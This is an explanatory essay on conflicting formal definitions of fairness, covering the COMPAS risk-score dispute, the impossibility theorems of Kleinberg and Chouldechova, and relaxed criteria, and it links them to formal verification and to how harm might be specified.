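# Conflicting formal definitions of fairness, and what they suggest about defining harm

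## What does it mean to define fairness or harm formally?

A formal definition of fairness or harm is a condition, written in mathematics or a logical language, that a decision or action either meets or fails. Such definitions matter most where software makes or guides decisions about people, in courts, banks and hospitals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* traces the boom in fairness definitions to a 2016 controversy over a risk score that American courts use. In 2021 the philosopher Brian Hedden discussed eleven statistical criteria of fairness.

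Formal work on harm is more recent than formal work on fairness. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) proposed a statistical definition, and *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) offered a different one. Beckers and his co-authors saw a practical need for a definition because the proposal for Europe's AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, and autonomous systems lack the informal understanding of the word that people use in their own decisions.

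A criterion is formal if anyone can check it from stated inputs without further judgment. "The lender approves the same share of men as of women" is formal because any two people with the same list of applicants and decisions will reach the same answer, whereas "The lender should treat men and women fairly" requires them to judge what is fair. Choosing a formal criterion still requires judgment. In this example, someone had to decide that equal approval rates were the right requirement and who counts as an applicant, and counting approvals can't settle either question.

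### Why a proof needs a formal definition

Programmers have long faced this problem. In formal verification, a developer writes a specification, a precise statement of what a program must guarantee, and a tool then tries to prove that the program meets it (*Intent Formalization*, 2026). A proof covers every input, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. Such proofs used to take experts years, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

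The guarantee covers only what the specification states. In an example from *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a developer wants a program that sorts a list, and specifies that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list has no items out of order. The developer forgot to specify that the output must contain the same items as the input, and the verifier had no way to detect the omission.

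A specification can also be wrong without being loose. *DafnyCert* (2026) calls a specification strong when it allows at most one output for each input, and provides a way to prove strength in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. This check would catch the sorting mistake, but not another example that Amster and colleagues discuss, a specification for removing the first element of an array in which a wrong index removes the last element instead. That specification fully determines the contents of the output, but incorrectly. The Dafny part of Amster and colleagues' benchmark contains 182 deliberately mismatched pairs of English requirements and specifications, and the verifier accepts all of them.

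It is sometimes possible to prove that a specification matches a requirement if the requirement is itself formal. If the requirement is a regulation or a designer's intention in ordinary language, this cannot in general be proved, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), and *SWE-Proof* (2026) states the same limit on its own guarantees. People or language models then have to review the specification, and they can make mistakes. When Amster and colleagues gave a single model both the requirement and the specification and asked whether they agreed, the model rejected 20% of the faithful Dafny specifications and missed a quarter of the cases in which the defect lay in the requirement.

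"Do not harm people" is a requirement in ordinary language. A developer who wants to prove an AI system harmless must first replace the word "harm" with a formula, called the harm specification. The proof will then show only that the system satisfies that formula.

### The vocabulary of fairness

Most fairness criteria concern tools that estimate whether a person has some property, for example whether a borrower will repay a loan or a patient has a disease. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) calls people who truly have the property positive instances and everyone else negative instances. "Positive" does not mean good here, since the property may be a tumour or a future arrest. The tool's estimate is a number between 0 and 1, called the score. Often someone then sets a cut-off and flags everyone above it, which turns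 the score into a yes or a no.

In an invented case, a tool scores 1,000 defendants for the risk of a new arrest within two years. It gives 300 of them a score of 0.6 and the other 700 a score of 0.1, and the court flags the 300. Two years later, the court learns which defendants were arrested again.

| | New arrest | No new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score 0.6) | 180 true positives | 120 false positives | 300 |
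| Not flagged (score 0.1) | 70 false negatives | 630 true negatives | 700 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

All the basic quantities come from dividing one cell by another:

- The base rate, the share of people who truly have the property, is 250 out of 1,000, or 25%.
- The share of people flagged is 300 out of 1,000, or 30%.
- The false positive rate is the share of negatives whom the court flagged: 120 out of 750, or 16%.
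- The false negative rate is the share of positives whom the court did not flag: 70 out of 250, or 28%.
- The share of flagged people who turn out positive is 180 out of 300, or 60%.

The same 120 people make up 16% of the defendants with no new arrest and 40% of the flagged defendants. The 16% is the false positive rate, because the standard formula, set out in lecture notes at the University of Toronto, divides by everyone who truly lacks the trait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy confuses the two shares when it describes the false positive rate as a share of those predicted to have the trait. A defendant who stays out of trouble wants to know how likely the court was to flag someone like him, which is the 16%, while a judge deciding about a flagged defendant wants to know how often a flag turns out right, which is 60%.

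A fairness criterion compares two such tables, one for each group, and requires certain numbers in them to match. Demographic parity requires the same share of people to be flagged in each group. Predictive parity requires the same share of flagged people to turn out positive, and equalized odds requires the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Calibration applies to the scores themselves. Among people with a score of 0.6, for example, 60% should have the property in every group. The invented tool is calibrated for the population as a whole, since 60% of people with a score of 0.6 and 10% of those with a score of 0.1 had a new arrest. The table is too coarse to show whether the tool is calibrated within each group.

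All of this assumes that the arrests recorded in the table accurately measure crime. If the police watch one group more closely, that group's base rate will partly reflect that extra attention.

### The vocabulary of harm

A table of outcomes is enough to check these fairness criteria, but it is usually not enough to check for harm. Suppose that a patient receives a treatment and dies. Whether the treatment harmed her seems to depend on what would have happened to her otherwise, which the records do not contain.

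Richens and colleagues provide what is needed to quantify this. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a person, and here survival can count as 1 and death as 0. A causal model is a set of equations describing how each variable depends on the others. In theirs, half of all patients are robust, meaning that they would recover from the disease without treatment. One patient in five is allergic to the treatment, independently of being robust, and nobody can tell in advance who is allergic. An untreated patient lives if she is robust, and a treated patient lives if she is not allergic. For 100 patients, the model gives the following results.

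| Type of patient | Number | If treated | If untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, not allergic | 40 | lives | lives |
| Robust, allergic | 10 | dies | lives |
| Not robust, not allergic | 40 | lives | dies |
| Not robust, allergic | 10 | dies | dies |

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened had something been different, and the model lets us compute it. The patient received the treatment and died, so she must have been allergic, which makes her one of 20 people. We then change "treated" to "untreated", keep everything else about her fixed, and run the equations again. Ten of the 20 would have lived, so there is an even chance that she would have survived without the treatment.

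Richens and colleagues measure harm by subtracting the utility she did have from the utility she would have had, counting only positive differences, and averaging over the possibilities. For this patient the result is 0.5. For a patient about to receive the treatment, whose reaction nobody knows yet, the expected harm is 0.1, since 10 people in 100 would die of a treatment they did not need. These figures depend heavily on the model. A clinical trial would give doctors the two survival rates, 80% with treatment and 50% without, but no trial can observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

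The calculation also used a baseline, the alternative action or policy with which the actual one is compared. Here it was no treatment. In the model of Richens and colleagues, the doctor could also have given another drug, which cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. The dead patient would have had an 80% chance of surviving on that drug, so using it as the baseline raises the harm from 0.5 to 0.8. If the baseline is the treatment she actually received, the harm is zero, because the two actions being compared are the same. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for picking the baseline. They treat it as part of the question, just as asking whether a drug is effective requires specifying what it is compared with.

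People with something at stake will choose different standards of comparison when they judge harm. Beckers and colleagues imagine a hospital where an automated system reads brain scans. The system is more accurate overall than human doctors, but it misses one patient's operable tumour, and she dies. Her family compares her death with what a human reader would probably have found. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, and that her death should be compared only with outcomes possible under that policy. A formal model does not settle who is right, but it helps the two sides see that they agree about the facts and disagree about the standard of comparison. That is a more useful disagreement than one over whether the word "harm" applies.

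The choice of baseline can create the same problem as the program that returned an empty list. If a harm specification uses "do nothing" as its baseline, a medical system that never treats anyone satisfies it perfectly. If the baseline is instead the treatment that clinical guidelines require, the same inactivity counts as harmful whenever a patient dies whom the treatment might have saved.

### What an impossibility result establishes

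When people propose several formal criteria for one idea, it may be impossible to meet all of them. An impossibility result is a proof that a stated set of conditions cannot all hold, except in listed special cases. The most famous example comes from voting theory, where the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for turning individual preferences into a collective choice can meet a short list of conditions, each of which looks reasonable, such as that no single voter dictates the result.

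Anyone who accepts the proof has to give up or weaken at least one condition, but the proof does not determine which. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) chooses among Arrow's conditions by elimination. It argues that allowing a dictator is unacceptable and that dropping the condition that protects unanimous preferences arguably defeats the purpose of choosing collectively, so it drops a requirement of consistency between choices from different sets of options. These arguments are about what voting is for and are not part of Arrow's theorem.

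Some concessions also help more than others. Weakening the consistency requirement helps little, because later theorems rule out a range of weaker versions too. But in the theory of fair allocation, relaxing a limit on how much information the rule may use makes satisfactory rules possible again, as *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) notes.

An impossibility result also doesn't show that the concept behind the conditions is meaningless. People kept holding elections after Arrow published his impossibility theorem about voting in 1951. Kleinberg and colleagues, who proved that no risk score can meet three natural fairness conditions together outside special cases, wrote that they did not intend to recommend how anyone should handle the conflict. Ben Green and Lily Hu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, object to calling such a clash of statistics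 an impossibility of fairness, which they describe as "mistaking the map for the territory". They have a point, because a theorem of this kind covers the conditions as written, just as a verifier covers a specification as written, and whether those conditions capture fairness is a separate question.

Two definitions can also disagree in some cases without being impossible to satisfy together. Researchers already use rival definitions of harm. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) compares a definition based on what would have happened to each patient with one based on average utility. The two disagree about the treatment above, which raises survival from 50 to 80 in 100 but kills ten people who would have lived. A cautious designer might still satisfy both definitions by choosing only actions that neither counts as harmful, as long as some such action exists and is worth taking. The fairness criteria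 usually don't allow this, because no predictor of any kind meets them all. Do definitions of harm conflict in that stronger sense, or do they only disagree on hard cases? And what can people choosing a definition of harm learn from those who have already had to choose a definition of fairness?

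## Why can a risk score not satisfy every fairness criterion?

The 2016 controversy that led to the boom in fairness definitions concerned COMPAS, a risk score that the company Northpointe developed and that American courts use when deciding, for example, whether to release a defendant before trial. COMPAS scores each defendant from 1 to 10 using more than 100 factors, including age, sex and criminal history but not race. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Journalists and Northpointe disagreed about whether the scores were fair to Black defendants. Each side relied on a different fairness criterion, and no imperfect score could have met both.

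### The dispute over COMPAS

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The reporters obtained two years of scores from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, kept only defendants scored before trial, and searched public records for new arrests within two years. They treated every medium or high score as a flag. The first four rows below are their counts, and the other rows are calculated from those counts by addition and division.

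| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

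Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had wrongly flagged 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white ones. Among defendants who did have a new arrest, it had failed to flag 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white ones.

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, the statistician Chouldechova (2017) calculated how such a gap could affect sentences. If a flag adds one year to a sentence, then among people who do not reoffend, the two groups' average sentences will differ by one year multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, that is about two and a half months.

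Northpointe replied that COMPAS was equally predictive for both races. Even by ProPublica's counts, 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants were arrested again. In a passage ProPublica quoted in its response, the company called the unequal errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores.

Researchers outside the company found much the same. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (September 2016), Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reported that 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants labeled low risk were arrested again, compared with 53% and 56% at medium risk and 73% and 75% at high risk. In *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* (2016), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues reported that 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants with a score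 of 7 reoffended. In each comparison, the rate was slightly higher for Black defendants, so the scores did not exaggerate their risk relative to that of white defendants.

ProPublica stood by its conclusion. It quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that such a score might be unbiased from the perspective of the person doing the sentencing but biased from the defendant's. ProPublica also wrongly stated that 45% of higher-risk Black defendants "were misclassified", compared with 23% of white ones. Those figures are the shares of defendants with no new arrest who had been flagged as higher risk. Among flagged defendants, 37% of Black and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest, so the error rate in that group was higher for white defendants.

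Flores and colleagues criticised ProPublica's analysis, arguing that Northpointe had designed the score for people under supervision after their cases had ended, not for defendants awaiting trial, and that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. The choice of cut-off does not explain the gap in error rates. When ProPublica flagged only high scores, the false positive rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white ones, and Chouldechova found unequal error rates across the whole range of cut-offs. She also found that, among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, number of earlier offences and seriousness of the charge.

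*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a more serious problem. ProPublica had assembled its data in a way that inflated the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates in the table, and the shares of flags that turned out right, are therefore unreliable. The false positive rate is calculated only among people without a new arrest, and the false negative rate only among people with one, so having too many people of one kind in the data barely changes either rate.

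None of these analyses measured crime itself. Chouldechova cites federal statistics showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people in the "no new arrest" rows probably reoffended.

With that reservation, both sides had the main facts right. COMPAS's error rates differed greatly between the two races, and a given score meant roughly the same risk for both. Could Northpointe have built a score that passed both tests?

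### Four criteria and the reasons for them

In symbols, where the vertical bar means "given", calibration requires that for every score s and every group

P(positive | score = s, group) = s

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities, so its defenders tested whether people with the same score were rearrested at the same rate in both groups. This condition is slightly weaker than calibration, but if it holds, replacing each score with its rearrest rate makes the scores calibrated. A 7, for example, becomes roughly 0.6.

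The moral idea behind calibration is that a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it. COMPAS does worse by this standard when the groups are men and women. In ProPublica's data, 61.2% of men with a high-risk label reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of women did. A judge who takes the label at face value will overestimate women's risk relative to men's. Knowing these figures would give the judge a reason to treat a man and a woman with the same label differently, which Kleinberg and colleagues want calibration to prevent.

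Predictive parity applies the same idea to a yes-or-no flag:

P(positive | flagged, group) is the same for every group

Chouldechova points out that even when a score is calibrated, the people it flags can turn out positive at different rates in different groups. Suppose that a tool flags everyone with a score of 0.6 or 0.9, and that both scores are accurate for men and for women. If 100 flagged men have a score of 0.6 and 300 have a score of 0.9, then 330 of the 400 turn out positive, or 82.5%. If 300 flagged women have a score of 0.6 and 100 have a score of 0.9, then 270 of the 400 do, or 67.5%. The flag treats scores of 0.6 and 0.9 alike, so it loses the distinction that made the scores comparable between men and women.

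ProPublica's complaint corresponds to a different criterion, equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced under that name. It compares people who turn out alike:

P(flagged | outcome, group) is the same for every group, for each outcome

One fairness criterion requires that defendants who will not reoffend be equally likely to be flagged as high risk whichever group they belong to, and that defendants who will reoffend be equally likely to be missed. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that if people who stay out of trouble get higher scores in one group than in the other, those with the higher scores have done nothing to deserve them.

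Hardt and colleagues also argue that equalized odds gives a bank an incentive to collect better data. A bank that knows a lot about its majority customers and little about a minority will make more mistakes about the minority, and creditworthy members of the minority will bear much of the harm. Under equalized odds, the bank cannot use its better accuracy for the majority until it is equally accurate for the minority. Hardt and colleagues also propose a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which applies only to people who deserve the good outcome. In lending, people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in each group, but people who would default need not.

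Demographic parity ignores how people turn out:

P(flagged | group) is the same for every group

This criterion fits cases where each group has an equal claim to something desirable, such as a job or a university place. Chouldechova considers it well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may sometimes require proportional selection, but hard to justify for predicting crime. Its practical advantage is that checking it requires no outcome data, so biased arrest records cannot distort the result.

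Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity. An employer could satisfy it by choosing carefully among the men and picking women at random at the same rate. It can also rule out perfect decisions. If 80% of one group and 60% of another would repay a loan, a bank that lends to exactly those people violates it. How much the second objection matters depends on whether the recorded outcomes are trustworthy, since a prediction can match a biased record perfectly.

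### Equal predictive value forces unequal errors

An invented example shows how the criteria conflict. Groups A and B each contain 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 30%. The tool finds positives equally well in both groups, catching 75% of them, and its flags are equally reliable, since 75% of flagged people in each group turn out positive.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Positives | 500 | 300 |
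| Negatives | 500 | 700 |
| True positives | 375 | 225 |
| False positives | 125 | 75 |
| Flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Share of flagged people who are positive | 75% | 75% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 10.7% |

A quarter of the flags are wrong in each group. That is 125 wrong flags among the 500 negatives in group A and 75 among the 700 in group B. A harmless member of group A is therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged as a harmless member of group B, even though the tool is unbiased in Northpointe's sense.

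If the designer now equalises the false positive rates at 25%, the tool has to flag another 100 negatives in group B. That raises the group's false positives to 175 and the number of people flagged to 400. Only 225 of those 400 people, or 56%, are positive, compared with 75% of those flagged in group A, so the tool no longer satisfies predictive parity.

To equalise the false positive rates while keeping flags equally likely to be correct in both groups, the designer could try raising group B's rate to 25% or lowering group A's to 10.7%. Raising group B's rate is impossible, because 175 false positives would require 525 true positives, and group B has only 300 positives. Lowering group A's rate is possible, but the tool would then make about 54 false positives there and could have only about 161 true positives, so it would catch 32% of group A's positives instead of 75%. The false positive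 rates would match, but the false negative rates would be 68% for group A and 25% for group B. Chouldechova did the same calculation for COMPAS and found that lowering the false positive rate of Black defendants to that of white defendants, while keeping the flags equally predictive, would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to around 70%.

Chouldechova's paper gives the formula behind these numbers. Take a group of N people with base rate p, and write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Write PPV, for "positive predictive value", for the share of flagged people who turn out positive. The group contains Np positives, and the tool catches a share 1 − FNR of them, which makes Np(1 − FNR) true positives. Each true positive comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. When PPV is 75%, for instance, there is one wrong flag for every three right ones. Multiplying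 these two quantities gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the N(1 − p) negatives gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate for group A is 1 × 1/3 × 0.75, or 25%. For group B it is 3/7 × 1/3 × 0.75, or 10.7%. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are equal, and the false positive rates can differ only because of the first factor, p/(1 − p), which is the odds that a member of the group is positive. Groups with different base rates have different odds, so their false positive rates must differ too.

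The formula partly supports Northpointe. Some imbalance in COMPAS's errors was unavoidable as long as its flags were equally predictive for both groups and its errors were not negligible. But the formula doesn't show that the imbalance had to be as large as it was or take the form it did. In ProPublica's uncorrected counts, the odds of a new arrest are 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, while the false positive rate is 1.91 times as high. The two ratios differ mainly because COMPAS flagged 72% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest and only 52% of the white ones. Flags on Black defendants were also correct slightly more often, which narrows the gap between the ratios.

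An exception is a tool that never flags a negative. Its PPV is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups, whatever their base rates. For example, a medical test that never gives a false alarm and detects 60% of cases in each group satisfies both predictive parity and equalized odds. But a negative result is less reliable in the group with the higher base rate. With base rates of 50% and 30%, 29% of those who test negative in the first group have the disease, compared with 15% in the second. This difference does not violate predictive parity, which applies only to people who were flagged.

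### The theorem of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan

Calibration closes the loophole because it covers everyone, including those with low scores. Kleinberg and colleagues proved their theorem for scores, so they needed a version of equalized odds that does not depend on a cut-off. They require the average score of negatives to be the same in both groups (balance for the negative class), and likewise the average score of positives (balance for the positive class).

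They prove that a risk score can satisfy calibration and both balance conditions only if the two groups have the same base rate or the available information allows perfect prediction. The core of the proof needs only school algebra.

Calibration determines the average score of each group. If 200 members of a group have a score of 0.3, their scores add up to 60, and calibration means that 60 of them are positive. The same is true at every other score, so the scores of the whole group add up to the number of positives in it, and the average score equals the base rate, p.

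Now let x be the average score of the negatives and y the average score of the positives. Negatives make up a share 1 − p of the group and positives a share p, so the average score of the group is also (1 − p)x + py. Setting the two expressions for the average equal gives

(1 − p)x + py = p

and rearranging gives

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. But when the base rates differ, p/(1 − p) differs too. Multiplying 1 − y by two different factors gives the same x only if 1 − y is zero, so y must be 1 and x must be 0. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, every positive must then have a score of exactly 1 and every negative a score of exactly 0, which is perfect prediction.

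The odds p/(1 − p) appear here as they do in Chouldechova's formula. In the example above, suppose the tool gives people calibrated scores instead of flags. Everyone who was flagged gets 0.75, and everyone else gets the true share of positives among the unflagged members of their group, which is 0.25 in group A and about 0.11 in group B. Positives then average 0.625 in group A and 0.589 in group B, while negatives average 0.375 and 0.176. Negatives in group A therefore score about twice as high on average as negatives in group B, although the scores are calibrated in both groups.

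The result holds however the scores are produced. Kleinberg and colleagues allow the method to use any information about a person, including group membership, and note that the theorem applies equally to human decision-makers, such as a judge who estimates risks by intuition. The proof also makes no assumption about why the base rates differ, whether because of poverty, biased policing or anything else. The theorem holds for whatever outcomes are on record, which makes it hard to escape but also means that a court cannot use it to determine whether it is predicting the right thing.

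Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible, but they do not guarantee that a given tool will meet them. Suppose that half of each group is positive, and that the tool predicts group A perfectly but cannot tell positives from negatives in group B, so it gives everyone there 0.5. Its scores are calibrated in both groups, but the average score for negatives is 0 in group A and 0.5 in group B, so balance fails. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score always meets all three conditions, though they concede that this score is not very informative.

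Neither exception helps much in practice, because a perfect predictor is rarely available and groups rarely have exactly the same base rate. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of the result, so allowing arbitrarily small violations of the conditions does not remove the conflict.

### Why demographic parity conflicts with the others

Demographic parity requires the average score to be the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. If the base rates differ, so do the averages, and no score can satisfy both criteria. Even a perfect score would fail demographic parity. It gives 1 to every positive and 0 to every negative, so its average would be 0.5 in group A and 0.3 in group B.

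The conflict with equalized odds has an exception, though a useless one. The flagged members of a group are the positives that the tool catches plus the negatives that it flags by mistake. Writing TPR for the share of positives it catches, which is 1 − FNR, the share flagged is

p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

Under equalized odds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups. When the base rates differ, the shares flagged can then match, as demographic parity requires, only if TPR equals FPR. The tool would then flag positives and negatives at the same rate, as a coin toss does. In the example, once the designer had raised group B's false positive rate to 25%, both groups had a TPR of 75% and an FPR of 25%, but the tool still flagged 50% of group A and 40% of group B. The same calculation works for scores, with x and y in place of FPR and TPR. Kleinberg and colleagues state the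 conflict between the balance conditions and demographic parity without exception, although a tool that gives everyone a score of 0.4 meets all of them.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) combines the three pairwise conflicts into one theorem. When base rates differ between groups, only a perfect score can be calibrated and have equal errors across groups, only a score with no predictive value can have equal errors and satisfy demographic parity, and no score can be calibrated and satisfy demographic parity.

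These results constrain a yes-or-no decision less than a score. Suppose the tool flags 300 people in each group, and 225 of those flagged in each group are positive. That meets demographic parity and predictive parity, despite base rates of 50% and 30%. But the tool misses 275 of the 500 positives in group A (55%) and 75 of the 300 in group B (25%). An unflagged person has a 39% chance of being positive in group A and an 11% chance in group B. Predictive parity compares only flagged people, so it cannot detect this difference among unflagged people, whereas calibration could.

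A court can also start from calibrated scores and meet demographic parity in its decisions by using a different cut-off for each group. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) assumed that a court weighs the violent crime it prevents against the number of people it detains, and that individual risks vary smoothly. Without any fairness condition, the best rule is then to detain everyone whose risk exceeds one common cut-off. The best rule that satisfies demographic parity, or that equalises false positive rates, generally needs a separate cut-off for each race. For example, it might detain white defendants above a 10% risk of violent crime but Black defendants only above 20%. The court could then treat two defendants with the same risk differently because of their race, which violates another idea of equality, that courts should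 hold everyone to the same standard.

Matsui Smola and Smola trace such conflicts to the 1960s and 1970s, long before COMPAS, when researchers proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests and showed that they could not all hold at once. Their own main result covers any finite list of fairness tests that each compare the average of some quantity in one group with its average in another. They prove that if the data on the two groups differ in any way, a model that passes every test on the list will fail some other test of the same kind. That failure may not matter, because the failed test may compare a quantity that nobody has any reason to equalise.

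## Does the conflict disappear if the criteria are loosened?

A court might accept error rates that differ by a point or two between groups, so a proof that they cannot match exactly could have little practical importance. Kleinberg and colleagues worked out how much room a tolerance gives. They let each of their three conditions fail by a proportion ε. If ε is 1%, for example, the average score of negatives in one group may be up to 1% above or below the average in the other. They prove that any score meeting the loosened conditions falls into one of two cases. Either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or the positives in each group have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε), where

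f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

When ε is 1%, f(ε) is about 0.105. The base rates must lie within 10.5 percentage points of each other, or positives must average at least 0.895, close to the 1 they would average under perfect prediction. But f(ε) grows quickly because of the square root. It is 0.32 when ε is 5% and 0.54 when ε is 10%, so at a 10% tolerance the theorem does not rule out base rates of 20% and 70%.

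The theorem only gives a limit, and the conflict in a particular case can be sharper. In the invented groups from the last section, the base rates are 50% in group A and 30% in group B. If the scores stay exactly calibrated, and the average scores of positives and of negatives may each differ by 5 points between the groups, then by the algebra of the exact theorem, positives in group B must average at least 0.825. A 10-point tolerance lowers that to 0.65. The tool in the last section gave them an average of 0.589, and its average scores for the two groups' negatives differed by 20 points. It would have to improve somewhat to meet the 10-point tolerance and a great deal to meet the 5-point one.

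### Keeping calibration and one equal error rate

A designer could instead keep calibration and give up half of equalized odds. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) show in *On Fairness and Calibration* that a calibrated score can give groups the same average score for negatives, the same average score for positives, or the same value for one weighted sum of the two kinds of error. It cannot do two of these at once unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

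A graph can show the conflict. Its horizontal axis is the average score of a group's negatives, and its vertical axis is how far the average score of the group's positives falls short of 1. If the score is calibrated, each group lies on a straight line through the origin, with a slope that depends on the group's base rate. Two groups with different base rates have different lines, which meet only at the origin, so both kinds of error can be equal only if the score makes no errors. Equalising one kind of error is easier, because the groups then have to match on only one axis.

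If each group already has the best score anyone can build for it, the designer can close the gap in errors only by adding errors in the group that has fewer. Pleiss and colleagues do this by replacing the scores of randomly chosen members of that group with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated because a random sample of the group contains the same share of positives as the whole group.

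In the invented example, positives have an average score of 0.625 in group A and 0.589 in group B. To equalise them, the designer gives a random two-sevenths of group A a score of 0.5. This lowers the average for positives in group A to 0.589, but it also raises the average for negatives in group A from 0.375 to 0.411, while the average for negatives in group B stays at 0.176. Closing the gap between positives therefore widens the gap between negatives, and nobody in group B is better off.

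The negatives in the two groups cannot have equal average scores here. Negatives in group B would need to average 0.375, but giving everyone in group B the base rate would raise that average only to 0.3. Pleiss and colleagues found the same problem in COMPAS. Matching the errors on Black defendants who did not reoffend would have required a score for white defendants that was worse than giving all of them the base rate.

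Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other calibrated score meets the chosen constraint with fewer errors, but they find the result troubling because the method could keep a defendant in jail by randomly discarding what the court knew about him. The method added few errors in one of their three experiments, which predicted heart disease in middle-aged and older adults, but the two groups' weighted errors in that experiment were almost equal to begin with. They advise choosing either calibration or equal error rates.

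### Accepting gaps of a few percentage points

Bell, Bynum and colleagues are more optimistic in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023). They report that many models can keep group differences in the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the share of flags that are correct within a set margin, even when base rates differ moderately. They support this with experiments on five real datasets. They suggest that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points in false positive rates may be satisfactory, depending on the use. A designer who knows the base rates and the tolerance can check whether such a model is possible before building one.

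A tool for groups A and B shows how this works with a 5-point tolerance:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 375 | 240 |
| False positives | 67 | 60 |
| Share of flagged people who are positive | 84.8% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 13.4% | 8.6% |

No gap exceeds 5 points, although the base rates are 20 points apart. The tool is more accurate than the one in the last section, whose flags were right 75% of the time. If the tolerance were 2 points and a tool caught the same 75% of positives in group A, more than 90% of its flags would have to be right in each group.

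This is consistent with the approximate theorem, which rules out very little at such tolerances and also requires calibration for people who were not flagged. But a small difference in percentage points can be a large ratio. In the table, a harmless member of group A is still more than one and a half times as likely to be flagged as a harmless member of group B, and ProPublica objected to a ratio of that kind.

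Bell and colleagues also found that more models can pass when there are fewer loans, job interviews or other resources to give out. Suppose a school can tutor only 40 pupils from each group, and 30 of the 40 flagged in each group need help. The flags are then right 75% of the time in both groups. The false positive rates are 2% in group A and 1.4% in group B, and the false negative rates are 94% and 90%. All three measures match within 4 percentage points, although the tool is no more reliable than the one in the last section. Yet a pupil in need has a 6% chance of tutoring in group A and a 10% chance in group B. When flags are rare, a tolerance in percentage points is therefore easy to meet and does not guarantee much.

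### Treating the score and the decision separately

Kleinberg and colleagues applied all their conditions to the score, and Chouldechova applied hers to the flag. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) requires the score to be calibrated and the decision to have equal error rates, and shows that these two conditions are often compatible.

Once its false positive rates were equalised, the tool in the last section flagged 75% of positives and 25% of negatives in both groups. In group A, 75% of flagged people and 25% of unflagged people are positive. In group B, the figures are 56% and 12.5%. The designer now gives each person a score equal to the percentage for their group and flag status, which makes the scores calibrated. A court that flags everyone scoring above 50% applies the same cut-off to both groups and flags the same people as before, so the error rates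 are still equal.

A court with a cut-off of 0.6 would flag nobody in group B. Reich and Vijaykumar prove that the approach works only if, in every group, the share of people who turn out positive is at least the cut-off among those flagged and below it among those not flagged. The designer therefore has to know the cut-off in advance. More informative data make this condition easier to meet, so they argue against withholding data from the algorithm to make it fairer. In their lending experiment, their method increased both the lender's profit and creditworthy applicants' chances of getting a loan, compared with leaving out sensitive information.

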